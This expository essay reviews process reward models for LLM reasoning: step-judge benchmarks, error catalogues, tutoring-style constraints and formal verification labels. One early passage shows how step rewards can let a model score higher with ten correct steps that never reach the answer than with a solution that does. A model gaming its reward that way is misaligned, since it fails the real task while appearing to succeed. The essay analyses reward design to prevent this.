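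*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports an experiment on logic tasks in which the reward was a weighted average of whether the final answer was right and how well the reasoning matched a correct trace. With no weight on the reasoning, training made the model worse at abduction (inferring an explanation from observations). Giving the reasoning a 20% weight was enough to undo this decline. The reasoning was scored against known correct traces, so the experiment doesn't show that an error-prone PRM would have the same effect.

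Step rewards can also make a model worse at the task. Suppose a model earns 1 point for each correct step and 3 for the right answer. A four-step solution that reaches the answer earns 7 points, while ten correct steps that never reach it earn 10. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for avoiding this, which is that every choice that maximises the total reward from the remaining steps must also maximise the final outcome. Judging each step accurately doesn't guarantee this, since all ten steps in the example were correct.

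Rewarding progress is one way to meet the condition. Each step earns the change in value that it causes. Suppose the model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem at the start, and its steps bring the value to 0.75, back to 0.5 and then to 1, when it gives the right answer:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 |

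The rewards add up to 0.5, the final value minus the starting value, because the intermediate values cancel. A step that leaves the value unchanged gets no reward. Every solution to a problem has the same starting value, and the final value is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The totals therefore rank solutions exactly as an outcome reward would, even if the estimates in between are poor. This is a form of potential-based shaping, a technique from the 1990s. The rewards indicate to the training algorithm which steps changed the chance of success, but like rollout labels, they miss errors that leave it unchanged. A student who turns 2 + 3x = 5 into 5x = 5 loses no reward, because the value doesn't fall.

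*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PRM scores but prevents them from rewarding wrong answers on average. Suppose three failed solutions have PRM scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With raw scores, all three would receive a positive bonus for a wrong answer. The method subtracts their average, 0.6, which gives them bonuses of +0.3, 0 and −0.3. The model can still learn that one failed attempt was better than another.

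### How accurate step judges are

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. A judge has to find the first error or report that there isn't one. In an early 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, their best process reward model scored 78.3 and OpenAI's o1-mini, which wrote critiques, scored 87.9.

Harder tests have since shown that these scores overstate how well judges can check difficult work. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts label 1,860 steps in olympiad solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In *AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, judges had to assess 888 university-level proofs, and the main score also took account of the reasons they gave. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison of the numbers, but PRMs clearly fell behind between the first two:

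| Test | Task | Best critique-writing judge | Best-known PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProcessBench* | Find the first error | 87.9 (o1-mini) | 78.3 |
| *Hard2Verify* | Find the first error | 69.7 (GPT-5) | 37.3 |
| *AdvancedMathBench* | Judge a proof and explain why | 65.1 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | Not tested |

GPT-5 did better on *Hard2Verify* when it only had to classify each step. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect ones, was 86.5%. Weaker judges marked almost every step as correct.

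The main problem in *AdvancedMathBench* was also that models accepted incorrect work. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was more balanced, accepting 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of the invalid ones. It scored 76.0 on verdicts alone but 64.9 when its reasons also counted, because it rejected some proofs without finding what was wrong with them. The stronger models released since July may well do better. Error rates on ordinary proofs may also be lower, because Kong and colleagues deliberately chose proofs on which another judge had been inconsistent.

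One remedy is to run the judge several times and accept a proof only if it passes every time. If a judge catches an error half the time, eight independent runs will all miss it only 0.4% of the time. But if the judge wrongly rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, at least one of the eight runs will reject it 34% of the time. Real runs aren't independent, so both effects will be weaker. Kong and colleagues used eight runs with their specially trained judge, which scored 82.1 for verdicts on a separate set of proofs and clearly beat GPT-5.5.

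Experts don't always agree about errors. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five experts gave the same answer, and discarded about 30%. The first three experts had all agreed on only 48% of even the faulty olympiad solutions kept from the hardest set. Leaving out the disputed cases probably makes judges look more accurate than they would be in use.

The first error may also be the wrong thing to look for. Kong and colleagues found that proofs by language models often contain a small slip before the mistake that invalidates the argument. Their experts therefore read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a minor correction could fix. A judge trained to stop at the first error might report a slip in notation and miss the fatal error.

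### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Outcome supervision rewards faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer, and such reasoning becomes more common as problems get harder. In *ProcessBench*, experts checked solutions with correct answers and found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% of those for one set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% of those for two sets of olympiad problems. The solutions came from open-weight models released by 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the trend held for every model.

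PRMs were poor at catching these errors. Zhang and colleagues tested publicly available PRMs on such solutions, and all but the two they had built themselves found the error less than half the time on average. The larger of those two averaged 58.1%.

Tutors that use language models have the same difficulty with students. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied students' written explanations of their answers to mathematics questions. One student subtracts −5 from −8 by taking 5 from 8 and making the result negative because the question contains negatives. This gives −3, which is correct. For (−5) − (−8), the same rule gives −3 again, but the correct answer is 3. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the cases in which students gave a right answer for a wrong reason. In both, a common faulty method happened to work for the numbers given.

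The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, detected 84% of these cases, compared with 57% for a small model trained specifically for the task. It also wrongly flagged 6% of the students who had reasoned correctly. Because only about 2% of all responses combined a right answer with bad reasoning, there were roughly four false alarms for each genuine detection. A teacher could ask the flagged students another question, but an automatic penalty would mostly fall on students whose reasoning was sound.

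Imran and Bulathwela then tested the same model on solutions from PRM800K, which, unlike the earlier ones, were written by language models. It detected 93.5% of the reasoning errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. The model again did worse in the cases where checking the answer can't help.

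## Do language models make errors that can be catalogued?

A catalogue of errors is useful only if learners make the same errors again. Researchers usually had to judge this from one or two tests per student, and some students switched bugs partway through. Language models are easier to study because a researcher can give a model the same problem thirty times without the earlier attempts affecting the later ones, and can inspect the network's internal workings.

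### Errors in long addition

Some of the clearest evidence comes from addition. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, had models add pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. The newest models they tested date from 2025. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and two kinds of error accounted for most of the mistakes:

- In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or doesn't carry when it adds up to 10. It might answer 895 to 534 + 261, where the correct answer is 795.
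- In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. Its answer to 555555 + 123456 might begin with 567900, as if the first number were 5555550.

Carry and misalignment errors together explained 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5. An error counted as explained if the first wrong digit fitted a close carry or the first six digits fitted a misalignment, so the whole answer did not have to match.

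A student whose bug is to carry on a 9 does so every time, but the models got most close carries right and failed on the others apparently at random. If a model fails on each close carry with probability p, it gets a problem with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 46% when p is 5% and n is 15. Bie and colleagues found that the position of the first carrying error often followed this pattern closely, though several models did better than it predicts on the last close carry. These errors are therefore more like slips than bugs, though they happen in known places.

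Misalignment is more regular. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, with a shorter group at the end for any left over. It was noticeably more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. A library of errors built from children's work would not include this pattern.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked inside Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, while it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the columns that produce it. Suppose the next two columns to the right add up to 14 and 11. Ignoring any columns beyond them, they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which the researchers call the carry potential, and rounding down gives the true carry, 1. In their account, the network makes a slightly noisy estimate of this number and then rounds it down. They put the standard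 deviation of the noise at about 0.05, which gives these error rates:

| Carry potential | Distance from a whole number | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.50 | Almost none |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 34% |

The fitted curve accounted for 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. It predicts which problems are risky and that a wrong digit will be off by one, but not which risky problems the model will get wrong.

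*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also describes errors by how often they occur. It attributes them to imprecise attention, the mechanism by which a network picks out relevant earlier tokens. Its formula matched observed error rates even in some tasks where the prompt spelled out the algorithm. The paper also reports some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic. If they do, no single buggy procedure would describe their arithmetic well.

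*Close enough?* (2026) notes that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often use tools for large calculations. The addition errors now matter mostly as a simple case in which researchers can see how a model goes wrong.

### One symptom with several causes

Wrong signs are a common error in longer calculations. A model writes a plus where a minus belongs, then does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal and Rajbhar, 2026) traced such errors in six open models. In 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task, layers in the last quarter of the network had settled on the wrong sign.

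The mechanism differed between models. Some had layers that pushed towards a minus sign whatever the right answer was, which closely resembles a bug. Others had layers that amplified whichever sign the network had already chosen. In Phi-4, about 15 layers wrote the sign redundantly, and intervening at the same depth as in the other models changed almost nothing. "Sign error" therefore accurately describes the written mistake, but it covers faults that would need different repairs.

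Older work on small, specially trained models also found systematic faults. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that some mistakes were detectable in the model's internal state before it wrote its first step.

### Answers that change between samples

If a model has a stable bug, asking again should produce the same wrong answer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this with at least 30 samples per question. They divided the error into bias, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers scatter around that average:

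error = bias² + variance

Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer. They used several versions of the calculation, with similar results. This table applies one of them, the Brier score, to invented results for a question whose correct answer is A:

| Answers in 30 samples | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
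|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D ten times each | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A 27 times and B three times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Part of the rise came from harder questions taking longer, but it also appeared when the researchers compared attempts of different lengths at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy.

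This is weaker evidence against stable bugs in long reasoning than it appears. In the last row of the table, the model makes the same mistake every time it is wrong, yet its error-incoherence is still 0.90. High error-incoherence shows that asking again would often give a different answer, not that the wrong answers differ from one another. A single gap in knowledge can also produce several different errors, as it did for the children whose bugs migrated.

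Changing the numbers in a problem is another way to test stability. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates new versions of school word problems from templates, showed that a model with a good overall score can still fail on altered versions. To find out whether a fall in accuracy comes from a bug, one also has to check whether a single faulty rule explains the model's wrong answers.

### Errors that models share

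Different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this most often among models that were accurate, came from the same developer or shared an architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

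Agreement can be much lower. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on graduate-level science questions. Among pairings of answers where at least one model was wrong, both models gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair of models and 2.1% for another. The denominator includes cases where only one model was wrong, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 87%.

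Multiple-choice questions are not ideal for finding shared bugs, because question writers choose tempting wrong options, so two models may pick the same one for different reasons. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, avoided this problem by studying free-form output such as code. They sampled outputs from five small models, found the invalid ones with a compiler or similar checker, and had a larger model write short rules to recognise them.

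A few rules went a long way. Qwen2.5-7B often used operators that don't exist in MLIR, a format in which compilers represent the programs they process, and one rule against three of these caught 35% of its invalid programs. Whether the rules also worked for other models depended on the task:

| Task | Errors caught in the same model | Errors caught in other models |
|---|---|---|
| MLIR functions | 69.4% | 24.4% |
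| Descriptions of molecules | 56.7% | 13.9% |
| Summaries that must not reveal private data | 83.4% | 68.1% |
| TypeScript functions | 68.6% | 65.3% |

The last figure is too high, because some rules learned from one model also reject valid code from another. The MLIR and molecule results resemble those for algebra, where mal-rules from one school only partly accounted for the errors of pupils at another. For models like these, a developer would need a new catalogue for each one, though sampling a few hundred outputs is much less work than testing a few hundred children.

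### What the categories describe

Most catalogues of reasoning errors use far broader categories than bugs. One of the best known is the set behind Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, a test of step judges with 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps:

| Group | Category | What the judge has to handle |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | A step that adds nothing |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step |
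| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A claim that contradicts established facts |
| Soundness | Step consistency | Two steps that contradict each other |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not in this problem |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | A false claim made with great confidence |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or assumption |
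| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | A subtly false statement that looks correct |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | Several correct solutions to one problem |

Song and colleagues chose the categories first and then created the errors. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert a fault of each kind, except for the last category, which has no faults. Five volunteers checked 10% of the results and judged over 92% of the changes correct. Inserting errors gives every category plenty of examples, but it doesn't measure how often models make each error unprompted. In the January 2025 results, the best model scored 68.8 and people scored 83.8.

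The categories describe what is wrong with a step. Turning 2 + 3x into 5x contradicts the rules of algebra, so it belongs under empirical soundness. If the model had written "clearly" before the step, it could also belong under confidence invariance. Neither label explains the error as adding before multiplying, so neither would help anyone predict the next mistake. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) instead sorts its test cases by the pattern of reasoning, which shows where a judge is weak but doesn't explain the error either.

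Some newer taxonomies are based on errors that models made. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) derived seven categories this way for models that read text from images, and told annotators to label the root cause instead of secondary symptoms. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which studies reasoning that changes to match the user's opinion, defines the root cause as the first logical breach. Both sets of annotators judged the written reasoning, so the "cause" is at best the earliest written error. As the sign errors showed, different mechanisms can produce the same written error.

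### Whether annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The law students who applied the nine categories of *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026) to answers about Vietnamese law scored 0.72. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, agreement between human and model annotators was at least 0.57, and all three sets of labels matched on 68.2% of a sample of 50 errors. Some disagreements were over whether a model had misunderstood a concept or reasoned badly with it, which resembles the old difficulty of telling a misconception from a bug.

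*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how misleading the resulting percentages can be. The study defined a fault called compositional collapse, in which a model identifies an important part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 served as the judge, checking for this and other faults in twelve models' work on mathematics problems in eleven languages. Collapse appeared to be the most common failure in every model.

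But 50.1% of the failures showed evidence of more than one fault, and the program recorded whichever it tested for first. When Beesetty swapped the order of two tests, the most common failure changed in eleven of the twelve models. Collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, depending on the order.

Native speakers then reviewed a sample. They and the judge almost always agreed on whether an answer was right (κ = 0.93), but their agreement on collapse was barely above chance (κ = 0.09). A second group of native speakers agreed with the first fairly well (κ = 0.66), so people could apply the category. The disagreement with the judge came mostly from its instructions. When the same model received the instructions written for people, its agreement with the second group rose to κ = 0.64.

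Some of the apparent failures weren't the models' errors. In one problem, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots, which changed the correct percentage of spotted puppies from 89% to 11%, but the answer key was still 89%. None of the twelve models got the problem right in either language, and the judge attributed most of these failures to collapse.

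Most of the models in this study were weak, and overlapping categories were least common in the strongest ones. Even so, a table showing that one model makes more "logic errors" than another means little unless its authors have checked how much the categories overlap and whether different people would assign them the same way.

### Predicting the next wrong answer

None of these taxonomies has to meet the standard of BUGGY's game, in which players had to predict a student's exact answers to new problems. One could apply the same test to a language model:

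1. Give the model a set of problems, sample each one many times and save the exact answers.
2. Using half of the problems, search for a faulty procedure that reproduces both the right and the wrong answers.
3. Run that procedure on the other half and record its predictions.
4. Compare these with the model's answers, and with a simple alternative such as guessing the wrong answer that other models give most often.

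The last step matters because a tempting wrong answer is easy to predict without any diagnosis. The problems should also have many possible answers, such as ten-digit numbers, because a correct guess among three wrong options could easily be luck.

Nobody appears to have published this full test for a language model. Kim and colleagues came closest. For TypeScript and the summaries, they learned rules on one set of tasks and tried them on another, but the rules only recognise invalid outputs and don't predict what the model will write. Bie and colleagues estimated their error rate from the same problems they used to check the pattern. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines the related question of whether circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as performing a task, explain a model's errors as well as its successes.

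The addition results suggest that the strict version of the test would often fail. If a problem has 15 close carries and each can go wrong independently, there are 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible wrong answers, and even a perfect description of the fault would not determine which one the model gives. A fairer version would have the diagnosis predict how often each answer appears over many samples. Errors from misalignment and from the layers that always push towards a minus are better candidates for exact prediction, because their direction is less random.

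### Training with named errors

A catalogue could still be useful for training even if it can't predict exact answers. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model, PathFinder-PRM, to classify the errors in a step before scoring it. The model judges whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as faulty algebra, and whether the step is inconsistent with the question or earlier steps. It then uses both judgments to score the step. Another language model supplied most of the error-type labels.

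They compared it with a version that only detected whether there was an error of any kind, and with a plain version that went straight to the score:

| Test | Two error types | One general error label | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the first error (*ProcessBench*) | 69.5 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| Detecting varied errors (*PRMBench*) | 67.7 | 67.3 | 64.9 |
| Choosing each step while solving problems | 48.3 | 45.4 | 45.5 |

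The two types helped slightly on every test. Most of the gain in the last row came from two small sets of competition problems. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the version with two error types solved two more than the version with one general label and three more than the plain version. On a larger set called MATH, it did slightly worse than both. Taking the most common of eight answers scored 48.0. Because the experiment used only two types, it can't show whether a detailed catalogue would help more.

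Training a model on catalogued errors is not enough to make it correct its own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) listed multiplication errors, including carrying mistakes on 9s and 10s, found in the work of two small models, and inserted such errors into training examples. The models did not learn to correct themselves. Several of the inserted errors were random changes to a number, so they may have been a poor imitation of real ones.

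Diagnosis seems more useful for choosing what a model should practise. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents DiagEvo, in which one model writes problems and another, the solver, learns by answering them. DiagEvo has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. When an attempt reaches a different answer, a third model compares it with an attempt that reached the common one, finds the earliest difference in the reasoning and records a general cause.

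In one example, the solver was given log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Its algebra produced 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3, but only the first is greater than 5, as the logarithms require. One attempt checked this condition and another didn't. DiagEvo recorded the cause as a missing check after an algebraic step and stored it under the skill of checking conditions. It then generated different problems that needed the same check, such as √(x + 6) = x, where the algebra gives 3 and −2 but only 3 works. DiagEvo marks the cause as mastered once the solver's answers to such problems agree at least 70% of the time on average, and reopens it if the error returns. A tutor's outer loop uses its record of a student's skills in much the same way.

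Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the Qwen3-8B solver scored as follows:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of this training | 63.4% |
| R-Zero, an earlier method without diagnosis | 67.8% |
| DiagEvo without problems aimed at causes | 69.5% |
| DiagEvo with only problems aimed at causes | 70.1% |
| DiagEvo with both kinds | 72.3% |

The fairest estimate of what diagnosis adds is 2.8 points, from 69.5% to 72.3%, because the versions otherwise work the same way. Wei and colleagues did not test practice that targeted a weak skill without diagnosing the cause, so part of the gain may come from concentrating on weak areas. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter diagnostician with a 235-billion-parameter one added only 1.0 point, which suggests that the quality of the diagnosis matters less than having some record of failures. This is consistent with Sleeman and colleagues'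 finding that explaining the diagnosed error to algebra students worked no better than reteaching.

DiagEvo also can't find a completely stable bug, because it can learn only from errors that the solver sometimes avoids. If the solver never checked its solutions, it would give the same wrong answer to √(x + 6) = x every time. The attempts would all agree, so the diagnostician would have no failure to compare with a success. BUGGY had the opposite limitation, since it could diagnose only students who repeated their errors.

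## Can tutors' rules and constraints judge a model's reasoning?

Suppose a language model solves 3(x − 4) = 18 in three lines:

1. 3x − 4 = 18
2. 3x = 22
3. x = 22/3

The correct answer is x = 10. The model multiplied the x by 3 but didn't multiply the 4. Lines 2 and 3 apply correct algebra to the wrong equation, so they carry the first error forward without adding another. A tutor's rules and constraints can check these lines just as they would check a student's, but their results don't all agree.

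### Four checkers and one mistake

| Checker | 3x − 4 = 18 | 3x = 22 | x = 22/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tracer with a buggy rule for multiplying only the first term | Wrong, with an explanation | Right | Right |
| Model tracer without that rule | Wrong, unexplained | Right | Right |
| Constraint: each line must keep the previous line's solutions | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Constraint: each line must keep the original equation's solutions | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

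Only the last checker rejects the lines that carry the error forward. In the first two rows, a tracer is assumed to continue from whatever line the model wrote. Errors never carried forward in the early LISP tutor, because students had to correct each mistake before going on.

The first constraint compares neighbouring lines. The original equation is true only when x is 10, and line 1 only when x is 22/3, so line 1 fails. Lines 2 and 3 have the same solution as line 1, so they pass. To apply the second constraint, a program can substitute x = 10 into every line. Line 1 fails because 3 × 10 − 4 is 26, not 18, and lines 2 and 3 fail as well.

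Neither constraint distinguishes 3x − 4 = 18 from 3x − 7 = 18, although only the first fits the bug. Kodaganallur and colleagues give a similar example, a word problem whose answer is 70 × (30 − x). A student who writes 70 × 30 − x has probably just left out the brackets, while one who writes 70 × 40 − x has made some other mistake too. The researchers want a tutor to respond differently to the two answers.

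They also found that one mistake can be flagged many times, as in the last row of the table. In SQL-Tutor, a single misspelled table name could produce a large number of error messages. Their model-tracing tutor reported only the first faulty step, because it didn't move on to later goals until the student had met the earlier ones. A developer who deducts a point for every failed line would deduct three points for one mistake, and more if the model had written out its later algebra in smaller steps.

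Both constraints catch this bug in almost any equation. The correct solution of a(x − b) = c is b + c/a, and the bug gives (b + c)/a. These differ by b(1 − 1/a), which is zero only if b is 0 or a is 1. Other bugs can go undetected, as adding before multiplying did in 2 + 3x = 5.

The constraints also have to handle valid steps that add solutions. Squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x is valid, but it introduces a false solution, −2, alongside the true one, 3. A constraint that requires both equations to have the same solutions would reject this step, while one that only forbids losing solutions would accept it. But the second constraint would also accept 0 = 0 as the next line, which is true but doesn't help find x.

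### Unexpected steps and retracted errors

Another model might divide both sides by 3 and write x − 4 = 6. This is correct and quicker, but a tracer whose only rule for brackets is to multiply them out will reject it. Both constraints accept it, since the solution is still 10.

A third model writes 3x − 4 = 18, then "Wait, the 3 multiplies the 4 as well", and goes on to 3x − 12 = 18, 3x = 30 and x = 10. The constraint on neighbouring lines rejects both the error and its correction, because the solution changes from 10 to 22/3 and back. A tracer also rejects the correction unless it can return to the original equation and look for a rule that applies there. The constraint on the original solutions rejects only the line the model retracted.

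That constraint has its own weakness, because it accepts 3x = 30 even when a model goes straight there from 3x − 4 = 18. The model may have noticed its error without mentioning it, or it may have added 12 by mistake and cancelled the first error with a second.

A single right-or-wrong mark can't describe all these cases fairly. Two would do better:

| Line | Follows from the line it uses? | True of the original problem? |
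|---|---|---|
| 3x − 4 = 18 | No | No |
| 3x = 22, then x = 22/3 | Yes | No |
| x − 4 = 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3x − 12 = 18, after the retraction | Yes, from the original equation | Yes |
| 3x = 30, straight after 3x − 4 = 18 | No | Yes |

The middle column shows where the new errors are, so a penalty based on it counts each mistake once. Someone choosing between finished solutions also needs the last column, because a solution that ends in x = 22/3 is wrong even if its later algebra is sound. A retracted line would keep its two "no" marks, but no later line depends on it.

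### How training data labels the later lines

Most training data has only one label per step. A difference Mitrovic and colleagues describe between tutors also applies to these labels. A model tracer evaluates the student's latest action, while a constraint-based tutor evaluates the state the work has reached. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the state, marking a solution as wrong from its first error onwards, as Uesato and colleagues did. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) does the same, using a parser to find the first error.

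*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first error, much as Lightman and colleagues did. In its example, which resembles the algebra one, a model drops a pair of brackets from a logical expression, then evaluates the altered expression correctly.

Neither convention works well when a model retracts a mistake. Marking all later steps as wrong penalises 3x − 12 = 18 and x = 10, even though the model had fixed its mistake. Discarding them keeps corrections out of the training data.

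Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested whether this matters. They gave three PRMs solutions with correct final answers, some free of errors and others containing an error that the model later corrected. The best PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones. For the other two, acceptance fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. Some of the drop depends on whether a corrected error should count against a solution, since a PRM that rejects such a solution has found a real error.

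Yang and colleagues then wrote two labelling rules: a step that builds on an error is wrong, and a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is right. They had a language model apply these rules, and trained a PRM on 1.7 million samples. For judging steps, its F1 score (which balances precision against recall) was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative. When choosing among 64 solutions to each of 500 problems, it picked a correct answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8%.

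Retraction also distorts labels based on rollouts, because a wrong line gets credit when a rollout corrects it. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for such rollouts and count them as failures. With one model generating the rollouts, the labels' F1 score against human labels rose from 0.52 to 0.69. A PRM trained on the corrected labels scored 44.3 on *ProcessBench*, up from 30.4. The score rose to 57.4 when the PRM also revised labels that differed strongly from its predictions during training.

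### Checking steps with solvers and proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A solver, such as Z3, searches for values that make a set of formulas true. To check line 1 with either, someone must write it as a precise claim: for every real number x, if 3(x − 4) = 18, then 3x − 4 = 18. The value x = 10 refutes this. The same method can confirm x − 4 = 6 even if nobody has written a rule for dividing both sides, because these tools use general mathematics instead of a list of expected steps.

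*LogicTrack* (2026) goes back as soon as a step fails one of these checks, so the model doesn't build on the error, much as the LISP tutor stopped its students. *Safe* (2025) first asks a language model which steps need checking, with instructions to exempt simple, intuitive steps but include every numerical operation. *FaithSieve* (2026) splits steps before checking them, because one written step often contains several operations. For example, "multiplying out and adding 4 gives 3x = 22" contains a wrong operation and a right one.

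Formal checks can also supply training labels for a PRM that reads ordinary prose. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a method called FoVer. They had small language models solve logic and grade-school mathematics problems in formal notation, then labelled 40,000 steps with Z3 and Isabelle.

In one FoVer example, the premises are A, "if A then B" and "if B then C". A model correctly derives B, then claims that C follows from B and "if A then B". C is true, so checking only the conclusion would miss the error, which is that the model cited the wrong premise. FoVer labels the step wrong because Z3 can find a case where B and "if A then B" are true but C is false.

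For the mathematics problems, they used the Isabelle keyword "sorry", which makes the program accept a step without proof. They put it on every step except the one they were testing, so Isabelle checked each step as if the others were right. Lines 2 and 3 of the algebra example would therefore pass.

PRMs trained on these labels became better at judging prose. On *ProcessBench*, the chance that a PRM would score a random correct step above a random wrong one rose from 67% to 77% for a PRM based on Llama 3.1 8B and from 76% to 86% for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. Using the PRMs to choose among seven solutions to a mathematics problem brought much smaller gains, from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama PRM and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen PRM.

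Formal labels can make a PRM too strict. One solution in the tests harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate line. The untrained model scored that line 1.00, and the FoVer version scored it 0.68. Checking steps separately can also miss faults in the structure of an argument, such as when a proof assumes its own conclusion. For simplicity, Kamoi and colleagues left out logic problems that involved assumptions, and they suggest adding a check of the whole solution to cover them.

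### Labels from Lean

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applied formal labels to harder proofs. Claude models wrote each step in both prose and Lean, without seeing Lean's response. Lean then checked the steps in order, and another model call separated mathematical errors from faulty Lean code. The first failing step and every step after it counted as wrong, so LeanPRM would reject lines 2 and 3, which FoVer would accept.

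This convention affects what the verifier learns. Its reward for judging a faulty proof is

reward = 0.7 × (share of right steps accepted) × (share of wrong steps rejected) + 0.3 for the correct overall verdict

where a share counts as 1 if there are no steps of that kind. All three lines of the algebra example count as wrong, so a verifier that rejects all of them earns 1. One that rejects only line 1, where the new error is, earns 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3, or about 0.53. The training penalises the verifier for separating a new error from its consequences.

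Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained for the same number of updates on Lean labels or on the human labels of PRM800K. Each test has its own scoring method, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

| Test | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (label every step of a proof correctly) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
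| *Hard2Verify* (judge whole solutions) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench (judge olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| *PRMBench* (find the first error) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| *ProcessBench* (find the first error) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The first row is the weakest evidence, because that test came from the same process as the training data. The gains on *Hard2Verify* and the olympiad proofs are more convincing, but they may come partly from training on proofs instead of short solutions. The researchers did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model, which would be needed to test this. When the verifier chose among 16 olympiad proofs, it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, only slightly more often than a random choice would (32.4%).

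### Sound steps that the checker rejects

The researchers started with about 17,800 theorems and ended with 10,634 labelled proofs, or about 60%. To check the labels, they had Claude Opus 5 read a sample taken before the final filtering. It judged only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct to be wrong, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled wrong.

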